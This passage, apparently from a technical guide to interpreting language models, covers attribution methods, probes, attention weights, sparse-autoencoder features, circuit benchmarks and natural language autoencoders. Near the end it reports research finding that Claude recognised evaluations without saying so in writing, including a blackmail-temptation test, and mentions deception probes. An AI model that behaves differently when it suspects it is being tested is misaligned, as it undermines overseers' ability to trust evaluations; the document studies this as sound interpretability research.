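Each feature should be large enough that removing it can change the model's output. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021) reports that hiding a single pixel had a negligible effect on a classifier of gravitational lenses. The study hid rings around the central galaxy instead, since the light in such images varies with distance from the centre. For ordinary photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that 35 pixels gave a good balance between sharp and smooth maps.

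Grouping also reduces computation. A long document has too many words to compute exact Shapley values for each one, but if it has 12 paragraphs, computing them for each paragraph takes only 4,096 versions of the document. This is also a reason to score whole sentences when a language model generates text. The drawback is that a paragraph with one strong positive sentence and one strong negative sentence may score close to zero.

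The replacement should be neutral for the model as well as for people. Zero is a poor choice when its meaning is arbitrary, as in a column that codes sex as 0 or 1. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that an all-zero baseline can then give counterintuitive scores, whereas an average baseline gives the same score however the column codes sex. For images, *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes patches of random pixels as an alternative to grey squares. If the two give very different maps, the scores partly depend on the choice of patch.

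A sensible way to choose the number of samples is to repeat the calculation with different random seeds and add samples until the scores vary little enough for the purpose. If two features score 0.30 and 0.28 with a standard error of 0.03, the result doesn't support ranking one above the other. Conditional replacement may need more samples, since Chen and colleagues found that its estimates converged more slowly as correlation increased.

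Poor settings often leave signs in the output.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion scores are near zero, but hiding everything changes the output | Features are too small, or the same evidence appears twice | Larger groups, or Shapley values |
| One high-scoring region covers several objects | Features are too large | Smaller regions |
| The model confidently favours one class when everything is hidden | The replacement is not neutral | Another replacement, or an average over several |
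| A feature that the model ignores gets credit | Conditional replacement with correlated features | Independent replacement, if the aim is to explain the model |
| Rankings or signs change between random seeds | Too few samples | Four times as many samples to halve the error |
| LIME's line misses the model's score on the full input | Features interact, or the kernel is too wide | Scores for groups, or a narrower kernel |

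## Explaining text that a language model generates

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, computing each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already generated. An attribution for a single label covers one output, but an answer of 100 tokens is a series of 100 outputs, each of which becomes an input to the later ones.

Suppose a user gives a model three facts and asks how many pens Ana has left. The model replies with one step of reasoning and an answer.

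| Sentence | Written by | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Pens come in boxes of 12. |
| 2 | User | Ana buys 3 boxes. |
| 3 | User | She gives away 6 pens. |
| 4 | Model | Ana buys 36 pens. |
| 5 | Model | She has 30 pens left. |

### Tokens, spans and whole answers

The target can be a single token such as "30", a span such as sentence 5, or the whole reply. For a span y, the usual target score is its log-probability:

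log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is all the text before the span. The software feeds the recorded reply back into the model and reads the probability of each token. A single run scores every token in the reply, but the caller needs access to token probabilities.

Explaining the log-probability of a whole reply can hide the effect on the part that the user cares about. Suppose deleting a sentence from the prompt lowers the probability of "30" from 0.9 to 0.3, which lowers its log-probability by 1.1. If the log-probability of each of the reply's 99 other tokens falls by 0.02, together they fall by about 2.0 and account for most of the total drop. A user who wants to know why the model wrote 30 instead of 36 can instead explain the difference between the log-probabilities of those two answers, which cancels changes that affect both equally.

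Many services also sample their replies, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. Scoring the recorded reply avoids this variation, but the score can fall when only the wording changes. If the altered prompt makes the model prefer "Ana is left with 30", for example, the score for sentence 5 falls although the meaning is the same. The alternative is to generate new replies and compare their meaning with the original. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) does this with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

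### Influence that passes through earlier text

The answer in sentence 5 depends on sentence 1, because 30 comes from 36, and 36 comes from 3 boxes of 12. But if the software deletes sentence 1 and keeps sentence 4, the model can still subtract 6 from 36. The probability of "30" hardly changes, so sentence 1 scores close to zero and sentence 4 gets most of the credit.

If the software deletes sentence 1 and has the model write a new reply, the model no longer has the number of pens in a box, so the answer will probably change. This second test measures the sentence's total effect on the answer, including its effect through the reasoning, whereas the first test measures only the direct effect.

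In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) argue that most existing methods miss the prompt's indirect influence on an answer, which passes through text the model has already generated. For each token of the answer, these methods score the influence of the earlier text, discard the scores for generated text, and add up the rest. Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, keeps the scores for generated text and uses them to trace influence back to the prompt.

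CAGE first applies an ordinary attribution method to every generated sentence, scoring all the text before it. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the others by their total:

Aᵢⱼ = max(0, Tᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, Tᵢₖ),

where Tᵢⱼ is the raw score of sentence j for sentence i. The resulting shares form a graph whose arrows run from earlier sentences to later ones. The table gives invented shares for the example.

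| Sentence | Direct share of sentence 4 | Direct share of sentence 5 | Share of sentence 5 under CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | | 0.60 | Passed back to 1 and 2 |

Sentence 1 keeps its direct share of 0.05 and receives half of the 0.60 that went to sentence 4, which makes 0.35. For longer chains, CAGE multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the paths:

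Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹.

The first term covers direct influence, the second covers influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series ends because no sentence can influence an earlier one.

As with Grad-CAM, the calculation discards negative scores, so evidence against the answer disappears from the explanation. It also divides the scores so that the shares of the prompt always add up to 1, even if the model would have given the same answer with no facts at all, so the shares don't show how much the prompt mattered. Walker and Ewetz accept these limitations because negative scores flip sign as they pass along the chain, and scores that don't add up to 1 can grow out of control. In their tests, dropping these rules usually made the results worse, though in one case discarding negative scores without the division did slightly better.

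### How well CAGE performs

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the simpler approach on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five underlying attribution methods. The tasks were arithmetic problems, questions that require combining facts from a long passage, and a task in which the model repeats some of the facts in its prompt.

Their main test replaces the prompt's sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and tracks the probability of the original output. An explanation counts as more faithful if that probability falls faster. They summarised the results with two measures, one of which also accounts for the size of the scores. CAGE won all 40 comparisons on arithmetic, with an average improvement of 16 percent. On the other two tasks, it won all 40 comparisons with the larger models and another 40 with the smaller ones, with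 an average improvement of 11 percent in each set.

These results are consistent in direction, but they are weaker evidence than 120 independent wins would be, because the comparisons reuse the same prompts and both measures rely on the same deletions. The margins also vary a lot. In one arithmetic comparison, the area under the probability curve fell from 0.285 to 0.221, while in one comparison on repeated facts it fell only from 0.185 to 0.184. CAGE's inventors ran all the tests. A prompt full of end-of-sequence tokens is also unlike the text the model was trained on.

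In a separate test that didn't use deletion, Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into the arithmetic problems and counted how many of the original sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. This test assumes that the model used every original sentence about equally, which may be true of a short arithmetic problem, but the researchers couldn't observe it.

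### Longer chains in conversations

The chain grows longer when a model acts as an agent, calling tools and using their results several turns later. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that promises a customer a full refund from her travel insurance. Ordinary attribution gives the highest score to the turn just before the promise, but that turn confirms the cancellation without mentioning insurance. The promise depends on an earlier decision about eligibility, which combined the customer's health reason with an insurance record.

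Tokengeist traces such chains by repeating the attribution. It selects up to three of the highest-scoring earlier turns, then explains each one that the model wrote, stopping when it reaches text from the user or the system. If it reaches a tool's result, it moves to the request that produced it. Tokengeist found 82–94 percent of the original sources, compared with 11–38 percent for ordinary attribution.

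Language models wrote the reference answers for this test, and people checked a sample of them. The answers show which turns contained the information, but not whether the model relied on those turns.

Tokengeist can also trace conversations from closed models by running the transcripts through an open-weight model. Tang and colleagues did this with conversations generated by GPT-4.1. They justify it by showing that the attribution methods rank in the same order whether or not the open-weight model wrote the text. But the scores still describe what the open-weight model responds to, and GPT-4.1 may have relied on different sentences.

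### Sentence scores from text alone

If an API returns only text, the caller needs several replies for every deletion. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) avoids these repeated calls by training a surrogate, a separate model that imitates the relationship between the target model's prompts and replies.

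ESCI first collects many prompts and replies and converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A surrogate model then learns to give genuine pairs a low score, called energy, and mismatched pairs a high one. Some mismatches pair a prompt with a reply from a person or another model, which teaches the surrogate the target model's style. Others combine part of a prompt with part of an unrelated reply, which teaches it which sentences belong together. In a test that required telling a reply's true source from a distractor on the same topic, the surrogate was right 57 percent of the time when trained with only the first kind of mismatch and 95 percent with both.

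A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences behind a chosen part of the reply. Its training minimises

E(selected, target) − E(rest, target) + λ × (amount selected),

where E is the energy. The selected sentences should fit the target well and the remaining ones should fit it badly, while the last term discourages selecting too many. After training, ESCI explains new replies without calling the target model.

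Rezaee and colleagues tested the selections on short biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. They prompted each model with only the selected facts, then with only the remaining facts, and measured how well each new biography preserved the target sentence. The table gives the first score minus the second, so higher is better. The scores in the first two columns are based on whether the new biography implies the target sentence, and those in the third on the probability of the sentence's original wording.

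| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, meaning | Gemma 2 9B, meaning | Llama 3.1 8B, wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.124 |
| LIME, adapted to text-only access | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.421 |
| Matching words between facts and reply | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.725 |
| The model's own ratings of the facts | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.180 |

ESCI clearly beats random selection and comes close to LIME on meaning. Rezaee and colleagues say that it also beats the models' explanations of their own replies, but Gemma's own ratings scored higher than ESCI on meaning. Word matching scores by far the best on wording but is mediocre on meaning. The number of facts a method selects also affects its score. Huang and Chan (2026) try to remove this effect in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*.

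ESCI's main advantage is that it needs fewer calls to the target model when there are many prompts to explain. Training takes 20,000 calls, while the LIME baseline takes 1,000 per prompt, so ESCI uses fewer calls in total after 20 prompts. A simpler baseline could delete each of 15 sentences once and collect ten replies to the original prompt and to each shortened version. That takes 160 calls per prompt, so ESCI would need 125 prompts to break even. The surrogate also has to be trained for each target model and kind of task, and it learns which sentences tend to go together, which is weaker evidence than an experiment on the model itself.

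### Facts the model already knows

Removing a sentence from the prompt doesn't remove the fact it states from the model's memory. In the biography test, the researchers told the models to use only the listed facts. When they removed the facts that ESCI had selected, Llama's new text still scored 0.51 out of 1 for preserving the target sentence's meaning, compared with 0.62 when Llama was given only those facts. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to memory, although the remaining facts may sometimes have implied the missing ones.

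Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested the effect of memory more directly. They trained three models further on cybersecurity documents and compared attributions before and after. Three of the four methods score a passage by its effect on the reply's log-probability, and their scores shifted lower after the training. The ranking of the passages also changed considerably. The researchers did about as well as chance when they used the scores to guess whether a passage's content was already in the model's weights.

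Trinh and colleagues call these attributions unfaithful, which seems too strong for a method meant only to measure what happens when a passage is removed. If the model would have given the same answer without the passage, a score near zero is correct. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from that score that the passage was irrelevant or did not support the answer. An easy check is to ask the same question without any documents. If the model still answers correctly, it may not have needed them.

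### The model's stated reasons

Users can also ask a model which parts of the prompt it used, but the answer is generated by the same process they want to check. Gemma's ratings did well in the biography test and Llama's did not, so such answers have to be tested for each model.

A model's written reasoning is both an account of how it reached its answer and text that it reads while writing the rest. CAGE deals only with the second role. A high score for "Ana buys 36 pens" means that, according to the underlying method, the sentence influenced the answer. The model might still have worked out 36 differently from how the sentence implies, which can be investigated by reading its internal state.

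Attribution can cast doubt on a model's stated reason. If a model says it rejected a contract because of one clause but still rejects it without that clause, the clause was probably not decisive. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model's reasoning by scoring how much the probability of each step depends on every earlier step. Across four reasoning models, the first and last steps seemed especially influential. The method assumes that the effects of the steps add up, so it can miss steps that matter only in combination.

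### Choosing the target, the unit and the budget

The target of an explanation should be the smallest piece of text that contains the claim being explained, such as a number, a name or one sentence. If the model reasoned before answering, the user also has to decide whether to keep that reasoning fixed. Keeping it fixed shows what the final step relied on. To find out which parts of the prompt led to the answer, the user should generate new replies or use a method such as CAGE to pass credit back through the reasoning to the prompt.

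Sentences are usually a good unit for prose because they are easy to read and deleting one leaves more natural text than deleting a word. They also reduce the cost, as the table shows for a 2,000-token prompt, assuming 20 replies per version when the API returns only text.

| Unit | Number of units | Runs with token probabilities | Replies with text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 2,000 | 2,001 | 40,020 |
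| Sentence | 100 | 101 | 2,020 |
| Paragraph | 10 | 11 | 220 |

A user can reduce the number of runs further by scoring whole paragraphs first, then scoring only the sentences in the top three. For a text of ten paragraphs with ten sentences each, this takes 41 runs instead of 101. However, sentences with opposing effects can cancel out within a paragraph, giving it a low score, so the user never scores them individually.

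When gradients are available, the number of runs need not grow with the prompt. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the effect of removing every token by partly suppressing many tokens at once in random combinations. For an error of ε, the number of runs grows in proportion to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε,

so halving the error slightly more than doubles the runs. Each run takes more computation than an ordinary one. The guarantee also requires that the combined effects of suppressing several tokens shrink quickly enough, which Liaw and colleagues checked on a small model with one billion parameters. Larger models may behave differently.

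No method is clearly best for long prompts. In the comparison by Trinh and colleagues, ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random deletions much as LIME does, was best at predicting the effects of other deletions, partly because its training resembles that test. TracLLM, which searches long prompts for influential passages, usually did best on tests of whether the top-ranked passages were necessary and sufficient for a correct answer. A user who can run the model only a limited number of times could start by deleting sentences one at a time, then delete the few with the largest effects together and generate several new replies. If the claim being explained still appears, the model may have learned it in training, or another part of the prompt may contain the same information.

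## Returning readings of the model's internal state

An attribution doesn't show what the model computed between the input and the output. An interface with access to activations can show this for a chosen layer and token. A language model computes a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long, for every token at every layer, so the interface has to reduce each list to something people can read. The table gives made-up readings of one such list, h, for the review "A dull plot but superb acting".

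| Reading | How the interface gets it | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Probe output | σ(w·h + b), with w and b learned from labelled examples | 0.94 for "contains a contrast" |
| Projection on a concept direction | h·v, where v has length 1 | 3.1 along "positive sentiment" |
| Active internal features | A sparse autoencoder re-expresses h | "praise for performers", 4.2 |
| Attention weights | The model computes them itself | 0.6 from "acting" to "superb" |
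| Text description | Another language model writes it from h | "Mixed film review ending in praise" |

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A concept direction v is often the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it. A projection of 3.1 means little by itself, so the interface should also return the usual range of projections on ordinary text.

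### Training a linear probe

1. Choose the property, the layer and the token position.
2. Collect labelled inputs and split them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Run the model on each input without changing its weights, and save h.
4. Fit w and b on the training set, usually by logistic regression.
5. Use the validation set to choose settings, such as the penalty on large weights, and the test set to measure accuracy.
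6. For a new input, read h at the same layer and position, and compute σ(w·h + b).

If w·h + b is 2.75 for the invented review, the probe returns 0.94.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a probe in much this way to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They ran GPT-2 Small on 47,144 training sentences and took the layer 7 activations at each sentence's last token. Their probe took internal features from a sparse autoencoder as input instead of h itself, and labelled 76.1 percent of validation sentences correctly. They set aside another 10,103 sentences for testing explanations.

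### Control tasks

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe memorising that "walk" is a verb, which it could do because activations usually reveal which word the model is reading.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Random labels reflect nothing about grammar, so the probe can only memorise them. Then

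selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

The table shows their results for ELMo, an early language model, with 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't help. Taking selectivity into account can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

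Other researchers have criticised the random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, which makes memorisation the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, because the activations also contribute if they identify each word. The paper's new kind of probe got 74.48 percent of random labels right, which made it look unselective, but another test suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which reflects both how accurate the probe is and how hard it is to learn.

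The best control depends on which shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

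### Inputs unlike the probe's training set

A probe returns a probability for any list of numbers. Suppose w·h + b stayed between −3 and 3 in training, and a new input gives 12. The probe returns a probability of 99.9994 percent, although no training example supports that much confidence.

Shortcuts can also fail on new inputs. If every contrast in the training reviews contained "but", the probe may have learned to detect that word. It would then find a contrast in "Nothing but praise for the cast" and miss the one in "The plot is dull, yet the acting is superb". Test sentences from the same source wouldn't expose the fault, so the developer should also test the probe on differently worded text from other sources.

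Suitable training examples are especially hard to find for properties that nobody can observe directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods trained on labels need cases where researchers know what the activations encode, which narrows the range of training data. A probe for deception, for example, might have to learn from lies that researchers instructed the model to tell, and could miss other kinds of lies.

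An interface can reduce the risk by measuring how far a new activation lies from those in the training set and attaching a warning if the distance is unusually large. It should also block a probe from running on a retrained model until someone has retested the probe, because training can change how the model encodes a property.

### Information that the model doesn't use

Even a selective probe that works on varied text doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Suppose one activation, h₁, encodes sentiment and another, h₂, encodes contrast, and the later layers compute a logit of 2h₁ + 0h₂. A probe can read the contrast perfectly from h₂, but changing h₂ never changes the logit.

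To find out whether the model uses some information, researchers change the activations and run the rest of the model. They can erase a direction v of length 1 by replacing h with h − (h·v)v, or steer the model by replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. In activation patching, they replace part of h with the value it takes when the model reads a different input.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates patching with the sum 17 + 25, where adding 7 and 5 carries a one. To test whether certain internal features store the carried one, the researchers overwrite those features with their values from a run on 30 + 47, which carries nothing. If the features do store it, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

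Patching uses values that the model produces itself, whereas zeros or strong steering can create activations that never occur normally. Any of these changes may also disturb other information stored in the same place, so it helps to compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. If the output doesn't change, the model may still use the information, because it may hold another copy elsewhere. Deleting one of two copies of "superb" from a review had no effect for the same reason.

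### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights take almost no extra computation to return, and they look like an attribution because they are positive and sum to 1. The classifiers at the centre of this debate compute activations hₜ for each word and combine them as Σₜ αₜhₜ. A heatmap of the weights αₜ seems to show which words mattered.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. For film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. For posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation with gradients was only about 0.1. The models were recurrent networks, in which the activations for one word also reflect its neighbours, so a high weight on a word doesn't necessarily mean the word itself mattered. In simpler networks that processed each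 word separately, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65 on both datasets.

Jain and Wallace also found very different attention weights that gave the same prediction. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". Another set highlighted "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but disputed the argument from alternative weights. The model's attention weights come from a component trained together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace inserted new weights for each review separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A film review has about 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them to one number, so many sets of weights will give the same result.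 Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

They then tested whether the models needed attention. When they made all the attention weights equal, a news classifier's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention can't explain much about a model that performs almost as well without it. In another test, they gave various attention weights to a simple model that processed each word without its context.

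| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| The original model's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| A model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all three tasks, while the alternatives did much worse on two of them. Attention therefore carries information about which words are useful for a task. But this doesn't show that the original model relied on words in proportion to their attention weights, and the low correlations suggest that it often didn't.

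Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention correlates with feature importance, and still concluded from human studies that it can't serve as an explanation. However, they measured people's trust and reliance, which don't show whether an explanation is faithful. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the debate over attention as unlikely to end soon. Transformers complicate the debate because even GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, each with its own weights. An interface can return attention weights, with their layer and head, as a description of how the model combined its activations, but it shouldn't label them as importance scores.

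### Ranking sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder approximates h as

h ≈ b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ,

where aᵢ is the activation of internal feature i, dᵢ is its direction and most of the aᵢ are zero. Researchers usually name an internal feature after the texts that activate it most. This describes when it is active but not how it affects the output.

The autoencoder that Xie and Al-Moubayed used has 32,768 internal features, and an interface can show only a few of them. They tested whether SHAP could identify the ones that matter. They chose 116 features that had a non-zero weight in their linear probe and were active in at least 5 percent of validation sentences, then used SHAP to score each one's contribution to the probe's output. They also trained a small neural network as a second probe. As a causal test, they steered each feature in GPT-2 and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful"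 minus the logit of "awful".

| Probe | Score | Agreement on importance | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

These are rank correlations across the 116 internal features. The importance column ignores signs and compares the size of each score with the size of the steering effect. Internal features with large SHAP scores tended to have larger effects (correlations of 0.256 and 0.279), but there were many exceptions, and the scores account for only 7 to 8 percent of the variation in the ranks.

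In the direction column, which keeps the signs, SHAP scored −0.054, so it gave practically no indication of whether strengthening an internal feature would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". The probe's weights scored much better, at 0.410, but they were poor at predicting the size of the effect.

The way the researchers averaged the SHAP scores probably explains much of the result on direction. For a linear probe, the score in one sentence is

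wᵢ(aᵢ − āᵢ),

where āᵢ is the average activation over 100 reference sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged this over 2,000 sentences from the same dataset, so the term in brackets averages out close to zero and its sign is mostly chance. The weight wᵢ keeps its sign.

Scores for individual sentences, which are what a record would contain, did better. For the linear probe, they still correlated only weakly with the direction of the effect among the internal features active in a given sentence (0.144 on average, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores). SHAP explained the probe, but the test measured GPT-2, which may use the same features differently.

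For the neural-network probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed with each other far better (0.42 to 0.80) than with the steering effects. Seeing similar rankings from all three would therefore have given a user too much confidence in them. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, and none of its results on smaller samples of 20 internal features remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

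### Finding the components a model uses

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, compares methods for finding where in a language model a computation happens. One part concerns circuits, which are sets of components and connections that carry out a task. To test a circuit, Mueller and colleagues patch everything outside it with activations from a different input and calculate

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty),

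where m is the difference between the logits of two answers, one correct for each input. If m is 4 for the whole model, −4 with everything patched and 2 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.75. The benchmark then measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits containing from 0.1 to 100 percent of the connections. Zero is therefore the best score, and random circuits score about 0.7.

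The best method overall uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, taking several steps between the two inputs as Integrated Gradients does. It scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". On difficult science questions with Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.22, which means its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour less well.

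Patching every connection separately gives exact effects but doesn't always find better circuits. It scored 0.02 with GPT-2 Small but 0.49 with a Qwen model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Occlusion, which removes parts of the input one at a time, has the same weakness.

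The other part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The score is the percentage of patches that change the model's answer as predicted. In the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a method that learns directions specifically for this variable scored 91. Selecting from the model's ordinary activations scored 73, and selecting from sparse-autoencoder features scored 65. Sparse-autoencoder features were generally no better than ordinary activations on the other tasks either. These features may still help researchers discover properties they hadn't thought to look for, which this test doesn't measure.

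No method found strong evidence that the models represent the carried one when they add numbers. The models may add in some other way, or store the carried one in a form that these methods can't detect. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries to the benchmark improved the search for variables by using nonlinear methods. These can find more complicated encodings, but like large probes, they may also learn to compute the variable themselves.

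An interface that returns a circuit or a patching effect should also return the second input, which plays the same role as a baseline. For example, replacing "Mary" with a random name would test something different from swapping "Mary" and "John".

### Text descriptions of activations

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe activations in prose. Each consists of two language models that begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives h for a single token and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces ĥ, an estimate of h. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover h accurately. The reconstruction score is

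1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The models scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from summaries written by Claude, and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training.

A description with a high score carries information about h, but some of its sentences may still be false. The verbalizer might even have learned a code that only the reconstructor could decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

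The descriptions helped Anthropic investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

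They also used the descriptions to steer the model. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the description's references from rabbits to mice, reconstructed the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed about half the time. This suggests that the description captured something the model used, though imperfectly.

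But the descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean history, one description included a historical source that wasn't in the passage. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly the same during training while the reconstruction score rose, so a better score doesn't imply fewer false claims.

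Readers can't check claims about the model's beliefs against the text, as they can with claims about the input. Anthropic looked for cases where Claude recognised a test without saying so, which Apollo Research expects to become more common. The descriptions mentioned a test in 4 percent of ordinary coding transcripts and in more than 5 percent of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in writing. More realistic prompts generally lowered the rate, as one would expect if the descriptions tracked something real. But in an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions showed recognition less often than Claude's own writing did, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparisons.

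The verbalizer might also infer things from h that the original model never worked out, which a linear probe has less capacity to do. Describing each activation also takes about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An interface could run probes, which need little compute, on the whole text, request descriptions only where a probe's reading looks unusual, and then use steering or patching to test what the descriptions suggest.

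## Checking that scores depend on the model and hold steady

An attribution can look sensible even if it depends little on the model. Before relying on the scores, a user can change the model, repeat the call under slightly different conditions, or run a second method. These checks can reveal a problem, but passing them doesn't show that the scores are faithful.

| Check | Extra work | When to run it |
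|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights | New attributions for a set of test inputs | Once for each model and method |
| Randomise the training labels | Training a second model | Once, if training is cheap |
| Repeat with new random seeds | A few more calls | For every record from a sampling method |
| Change the input slightly | Ten or more calls | For important records and a sample of others |
| Run another method | One call per method | For important records |

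A caller who reaches the model through an API usually can't randomise its weights or retrain it, so the provider has to run the first two checks.

### Randomising the model

An edge detector traces the outlines in a photograph without using a trained model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector's output closely resembles some saliency maps, so a neat outline of a bird is not evidence that a map depends on the classifier. They proposed two tests for this dependence.

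The first test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and generates a new explanation for the same image. For a large image classifier, the researchers randomised 17 blocks of layers in turn, from the output down to the input, and compared each new map with the original. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact.

The second test trains the same kind of network on shuffled labels. The researchers trained each network until it got more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels right, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. If an explanation of a medical scan were the same for such a network as for one trained on the real labels, it couldn't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

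The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. After training on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps did change, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them.

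Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results because both multiply gradients by input values. A four-pixel linear model with invented numbers shows the effect of this multiplication.

| | Background | Background | Digit | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Trained weight | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
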